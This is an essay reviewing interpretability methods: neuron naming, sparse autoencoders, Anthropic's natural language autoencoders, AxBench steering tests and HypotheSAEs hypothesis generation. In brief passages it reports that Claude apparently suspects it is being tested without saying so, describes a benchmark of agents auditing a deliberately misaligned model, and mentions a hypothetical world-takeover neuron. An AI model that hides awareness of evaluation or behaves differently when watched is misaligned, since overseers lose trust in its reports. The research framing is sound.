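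He also doubts that good names would be enough. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The newspaper illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, turns out to be part of a plan to take over the world. According to HeadTopics, he argues that understanding a network requires explaining how its neurons connect into circuits, not just what each one responds to.

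The complaint about loose definitions bears directly on the 90% figure, and the companion only partly answers it. Counting modes by their connections depends less on taste than asking whether inputs look related, but someone still has to decide when two patterns of connection are different enough to count as two modes. That decision can change the count, as with the neuron for "John", which seems to have two jobs judging by its inputs but one judging by its output. Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they contribute to the output, and find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still do unrelated things at different times.

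Nanda and Cammarata seem to disagree less about circuits than the headlines suggest, since the essay also recommends studying circuits and argues that explaining each neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain. The companion also traces circuits. The worry about completeness remains, and it applies at least as much to SAE latents.

Others were blunter. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University sees little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That figure doesn't directly contradict the 90%, because knowing a neuron's main job falls far short of knowing how the network uses it.

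### Can a broad enough name fit anything?

A critic could object that a determined observer will always find something the examples have in common. If "V shape" hadn't worked, "objects with a front" might have. Cats, cars and snails are also all "things", but names this broad cover every example only because they exclude almost nothing.

"V shape" is a better name because it implies that rounded objects shouldn't activate the neuron, and they don't. Measuring activation rates would make the name more convincing. A researcher could write down the name, have other people collect a few hundred V-shaped objects and a few hundred near misses without seeing the neuron's activity, and then report what share of each group activates it. The near misses would test whether the neuron responds only to objects that fit the name. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether a Dobermann's narrow face should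 count as V-shaped, so someone who already knew the result could claim it as a success either way.

Chains of association are harder to test than shapes. Cammarata says odd mixtures usually come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up related features as it learns. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but a long enough chain can link almost anything. For example, "do it yourself" can be linked to hammers, and hammers to hammerhead sharks, so the same reasoning could explain a neuron that detected both "iy" and sharks.

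We can check the story by watching training, because the links have to appear in the right order. If the response to "do it yourself" came before the response to "diy", the story would be false. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow during training, and the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

He also describes a neuron that was active on "pr", on web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. The decoding is strong evidence, since a base64 string has only one decoding. Translation leaves more room for choice, because a Bengali word often has several English equivalents and only one needs to begin with "pr" for a match.

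Another check would be to test the describer on mixtures that are known to be arbitrary. Take two unrelated neurons, combine their top examples, and ask for the one main job of the supposed neuron. Suppose the describer finds a unifying name for 60% of these fakes and never fails on a real single-job neuron. If a share m of the network's neurons are true mixtures, it will report that

(1 − m) + 0.6m

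of all neurons have one job. For this to equal 90%, m has to be 25%, so there would be two and a half times as many mixtures as the audit suggests. The 60% is invented. But the random sentences in the BERT study served the same purpose there, and without a number of this kind it is hard to know what the 90% means.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how hard a network is to interpret depends on the prompts one tests. One purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. The Colorado neuron's tornado mode is a harmless example of something a smaller sample could easily have missed.

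### Descriptions in place of latents

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), published in May 2026, need no separate naming step because they encode each activation as a passage of prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a verbalizer, which writes the description, together with a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from it. They score the pair on how accurate the rebuilt activation is.

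In Anthropic's example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the descriptions showed that it planned to end the line with "rabbit" before it reached that word. An SAE might reveal this through a latent for rabbits, but a reader would have to work out that the latent represented a planned word and not one already in the text.

However, the descriptions don't have to be true for the training score to be good. If the verbalizer always wrote "car" for "cat" and "cat" for "car", and the reconstructor swapped them back, every activation would be reconstructed just as accurately, but every description of a cat or a car would be false. The same ambiguity arises with the matrices R and R⁻¹, since each undoes the other and we can't detect either from the data. Such a complete swap is unlikely if both models begin as ordinary language models, because they start with the usual meanings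 of words.

Smaller falsehoods are a more realistic danger. Suppose an activation is 3a + 0.2b, where a stands for "a poem about animals" and b for "the next rhyme is rabbit", and the two directions have length one and are at right angles. If the description gets the poem right but gives another rhyme, whose direction c also has length one and is at right angles to both, the rebuilt activation is 3a + 0.2c. The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, less than 1% of the activation's squared length of 9.04. The score hardly changes, but a reader who wanted to know about the rhyme would be misled. A claim that the reconstructor ignores wouldn't affect the score at all.

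Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and that they depend on which layer the activation comes from. He recommends using another method to check even a recurring theme before treating it as a finding. Repetition is weak evidence because a theme can recur simply because the verbalizer tends to mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues follow a similar rule in their audits of Claude. The descriptions suggested, for example, that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. But a language model describing an activation from an artificial-looking prompt might write that simply because it is a likely thing to write. The researchers therefore present such findings as case studies and support them with independent methods.

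There is some direct evidence that the descriptions can be right. Dubach reports that when Anthropic's researchers edited a description and used the changed version to intervene in the model, its output changed. In those examples, the edited words corresponded to something the model uses. As with steering an SAE latent, this doesn't show that the rest of the description is accurate.

The researchers also tested NLAs on a benchmark where AI agents try to find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to an NLA did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful leads. But an agent can follow up ten descriptions and discard the nine that turn out to be false, so success on this test is weak evidence of how often a single description is true.

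## Finding concepts nobody had asked about

Many people now defend SAEs as a source of leads, and NLA descriptions proved useful in the same way. A dictionary is useful if it suggests something the researcher hadn't thought of, even if many of its latents are mixtures or have poor names.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs' disappointing results come from tasks where the concept is known in advance, and their successes from tasks where it isn't. A researcher who wants to know whether a text mentions dogs, or wants a model to flatter people less, supplies the concept herself. If she asks what makes people click on a headline, she is still looking for the concept and so can't label examples of it.

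They use "unknown" in a weak sense. A researcher may be familiar with the concept of surprise, but it still counts as unknown if she couldn't have said beforehand that it predicts clicks. So the argument requires only that SAEs supply a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to write, even if people are already familiar with all of them.

### When the concept is known

The largest test of steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels of existing Gemma Scope SAEs. They gave the supervised methods 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. Some test examples were deliberately tricky, using a related word in a different sense.

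One of the simplest competing methods was difference-in-means, the calculation that gave the refusal direction in Qwen. Projecting a new activation onto a direction found this way measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations steers the model.

To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (a), followed the instruction (b) and read as fluent text (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean

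3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A response with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. So a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question.

Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, steered best, followed by finetuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Labels are also no longer very hard to get when the concept is known. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 cost less than a cent.

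*AxBench* tests the labels of latents as well as their directions. The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, so each should have had a latent, but a wrong label would count against the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the latents. This suggests that at least some of the gap came from choosing the wrong latents. But the improvement requires supervision, and avoiding supervision is much of the reason for using an SAE.

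For detection, Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a tweet was happy. They trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations and on SAE codes computed from those activations. The SAE classifiers didn't outperform the ordinary ones, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

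A simple explanation is that an SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. But discarding irrelevant information can still help a classifier that has few examples, and DeepMind's team had hoped for a similar benefit when detecting harmful intent. The tests with scarce and noisy data are therefore more informative than the theoretical point, and their results were also unfavorable to SAEs.

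### From headlines to hypotheses

The main evidence that SAEs are good at finding unknown concepts comes from HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a text predicts some outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five people wrote the position paper, so its argument relies partly on their own results.

HypotheSAEs works as follows:

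1. Turn each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers with one of OpenAI's embedding models, and train a small TopK SAE on the vectors.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave only 20 of them in use.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this three times and keep the name that best separates other strong examples from weak ones.
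4. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts fit each name, and test whether these marks predict the outcome.

The last step uses only the latents' names, so a hypothesis from an unreliable latent can still pass if the name describes something that predicts the outcome. The result is about headlines or reviews, so it doesn't depend on whether the latent is one of the embedding model's own concepts. This makes HypotheSAEs much easier to validate than a claim about a network's concepts, but its success provides little support for such a claim.

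Movva and colleagues applied it to three datasets. The first contains headlines from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. They took the most and least clicked headlines from each experiment and tried to predict which got more clicks. The second dataset contains 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third contains about 114,000 excerpts from speeches in the 2005–07 US Congress, with the speaker's party.

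They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts and names the groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and then names its units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many remained significant on held-out texts when all 20 were in the same regression, after a correction for testing 20 at once.

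| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs has a clear lead, and on the speeches it cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while NLParam cost about $70 and took 15 hours. For that reason, NLParam and HypoGeniC were run on only 20,000 texts from each of the two larger datasets. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, a weaker model than the one that named the SAE's latents. A current language model that can read far more examples at once might narrow the gap.

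The count also makes the lists look more varied than they are. Of the 15 Yelp hypotheses, one is about rude staff, another is about criticism of how staff behave, and a third is about rude or unprofessional staff or management. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even hypotheses that overlap this much can each be significant. Movva and colleagues object that some of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, such as disappointment with the whole meal, merely restate the rating. But their own list includes enthusiastic exclamation marks and calling the food mediocre, which aren't much further from the rating.

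### New compared with what?

To test novelty, Movva and colleagues checked whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier findings. For the speeches, they compared the hypotheses with a published list of 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. A classifier using only the phrases had an AUC of 0.61, meaning that it scored a random speech from one party higher than a random speech from the other 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then ran HypotheSAEs again to generate 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding these raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them stayed significant alongside the phrases.

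For the headlines, they compared their results with five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model. Adding their own 15 hypotheses to those five raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

These tests show that the hypotheses contain information that a particular list lacks, but not that anyone would find them surprising. Criticism of the Iraq war and of tax breaks for the wealthy were among the concepts that marked Democratic speakers, and a person who followed American politics in 2006 would have guessed both. The results about headlines are more interesting. Earlier work had found that negative words attract clicks, and HypotheSAEs narrowed this to concepts such as embarrassment and offensive behaviour. It also found that headlines about helping a community got fewer clicks, which an editor might well not have thought to test.

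*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the project in which four chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas, looked for concepts that were new in a much stronger sense. Its researchers searched for directions that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects, without using an SAE. They kept a concept only if it helped another copy of the network choose better moves and contained something that human games don't. The grandmasters studied example positions with AlphaZero's moves, then solved more positions of the same kind.

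Teaching a concept by example doesn't require naming it. This is an advantage over the work with NMF, which searched for recognisable patterns on a chessboard. But the filters still keep only concepts that can be learned from a modest number of positions. If AlphaZero has concepts that can't be taught this way, the project would have discarded them before a grandmaster saw them.

### Looking for differences between models

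HypotheSAEs needs an outcome to predict. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked the more open question of how two collections of text differ. They passed the texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which latents of an existing SAE were active in each text. Then they looked for latents active in a larger share of the texts in one collection than in the other.

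They used this to compare Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4's responses pointed out ambiguities more often than those of any other model, by about 20 percentage points. One prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4's response pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket. Because this behavior isn't a fault, someone testing models against a list of known faults could easily have missed it.

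On average, the SAE found larger differences than two methods that relied only on language models, and in most comparisons it used about half to an eighth as many tokens. Jiang and colleagues also found a pattern that few people would have thought to look for. In the training data of the open model Tulu 3, maths prompts in a certain format came with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the trained model had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format.

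Peng, Movva and colleagues also give examples from inside a model. When Anthropic's researchers asked a language model to add 36 and 59, they found one latent for a final digit of 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50, which together lead to 95. The researchers didn't have to guess beforehand that the model would split the calculation this way, although they did choose to ask about addition.

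### How expectations come back

A search for unknown concepts still needs some way to choose among thousands of latents. HypotheSAEs selects those that predict an outcome, such as clicks. A property of headlines unrelated to clicks won't appear among the 20 results, however important it is in other ways. The outcome also affects the dictionary, because Movva and colleagues chose the number of latents and the sparsity level by how well the selected latents predicted the outcome on validation data. They used two SAEs together for the headlines, with 256 and 32 latents, and one with 4,096 latents for the speeches.

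The researcher also decides what to hold constant. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker in Congress was "I ask unanimous consent", a routine procedural phrase. Republicans had the majority in both chambers at the time, and the majority runs most of the day's business. The phrase may therefore reflect Republicans' control of Congress more than their views. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheseSAEs so that it can account for such factors when selecting latents. The extension is useful, but it works only for factors that someone thinks to specify.

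A latent's name can be more or less general. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, the strongest examples for one latent might suggest "articles about Napoleon" although it responds to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues call the right level "a judgment call" that depends on what the user needs. For Wikipedia, they showed GPT-4o a wider range of examples to make its names about as specific as the topics human editors had assigned. They then tested whether the method could recover those same topics. It matched two of the five exactly and came close on the other three, but the test would have been more convincing if they had chosen the level of detail without looking at the topics.

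Jiang and colleagues needed a way to define "interesting" when they searched for pairs of concepts that occur together. They measured how strongly two latents are linked by

NPMI = log(p_ij / (p_i p_j)) / (−log p_ij)

where p_i and p_j are the shares of texts in which each is active, and p_ij is the share in which both are. If two latents are each active in 1% of texts and both in 0.5%, the NPMI is about 0.74. If they were independent, it would be 0.

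To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs with a high NPMI whose labels had dissimilar meanings. In a collection of internet comments, this revealed links between offensive language and mentions of race, gender and religion. But the filter relies only on the labels to exclude obvious pairs. If a text collection consistently linked poverty with crime, the filter might discard that link because the two words seem related, even though someone looking for bias would want to know about it.

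The comparison of models used a similar filter. A language model read the labels of the 200 latents with the largest differences and picked out the most "significant, interesting" ones. Some candidates were also missing from the start. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the SAE's 65,536 latents, and suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which made the SAE, had removed many harmful features. Removing them is understandable for a public tool, but could leave a serious gap for someone looking for harmful behaviour.

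### False hypotheses and missing ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that unreliable latents are less of a problem in discovery than in detection, because the researcher can check each hypothesis afterwards. If a latent suggests that surprise attracts clicks, she can label new headlines for surprise and see whether the surprising ones get more clicks. If she thinks a latent for "rabbit" shows a model planning a rhyme, she can change the latent and see whether the rhyme changes.

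If a correctly named hypothesis reaches the test, the examples its latent missed don't distort the result. Suppose surprise appears in 10% of headlines and raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 60%, but because of absorption, the latent for surprise responds to only half of these headlines. If the regression selects this latent and GPT-4o names it correctly, GPT-4o-mini will mark all the surprising headlines, including those the latent missed, so the test will measure the full effect.

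But the gaps make the regression less likely to select the latent. The variance that a yes-or-no property explains is p(1 − p)S², where p is how often it is present and S is the difference it makes to the average outcome. For surprise itself, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009. The faulty latent has a p of 0.05 and an S of about 0.095, which gives only 0.0004. If 20 other latents explain more than that, the regression is likely to leave this one out, and then nobody will test surprise, although it would have passed.

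A poor name can lose a finding in the same way. Movva and colleagues prove that if the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the effect of a named concept differs from the effect of its latent by at most

(1 − q) / r

q measures how well the name fits the latent. It is either the share of texts with the concept that activate the latent or the share of activating texts that have the concept, whichever is smaller. r is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share that don't activate the latent. If q is 0.9 and r is 0.95, the two effects differ by at most 0.11, so if the latent has an effect of 0.3, the named concept has an effect of at least 0.19. If q is only 0.6 and r is unchanged, the effects can differ by up to 0.42, so a latent effect of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that the concept has any effect.

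Researchers generated ten names for each of 20 Yelp latents and found that the choice of name can matter a lot. One latent's best name, about disputes over bills and refunds, explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Its worst name, about restaurants responding to complaints, explained 0.3%, which wasn't significant. A researcher who had only the worst name would have correctly rejected it as a predictor of ratings, but wouldn't have learned that billing disputes predict low ratings.

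Other concepts have no latent to begin with. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs already trained on outside text, and describes that training as the step that generates the hypotheses. The candidate concepts are therefore fixed before the researcher brings her own data. If the training text rarely mentioned a concept that matters in her data, testing the existing latents, however carefully, won't add it.

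Movva and colleagues measured how much predictive performance their method lost at each step. For the headlines, predictions from the SAE's full code had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about clicks that the latents don't capture. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. The main loss came from replacing latents with names on Yelp, and from keeping only 20 latents for the speeches. These figures show where the method could be improved, but they don't identify the missing concepts. Even if there were no loss, concepts could still be missing, because one concept can predict an outcome just as well as another that usually accompanies it.

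Interventions have the same limitation. Switching off a latent can show that a model doesn't use it as expected, but nobody can switch off a latent that the dictionary lacks. Someone who misses a good hypothesis about headlines loses only a few clicks, but Peng, Movva and colleagues also recommend SAEs for finding out which features a language model uses in high-stakes decisions such as hiring. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a hiring model may conclude that it is fair when the dictionary had no latent for the problem.

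You can estimate how often a search misses things by hiding something in the data and checking whether the search finds it. Jiang and colleagues mixed ten artificial texts into 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, some explained baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE recovered these links, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time when the texts were reordered. An auditor could plant many more examples and report the share she recovered, but that share would apply only to problems like those she had thought to plant.
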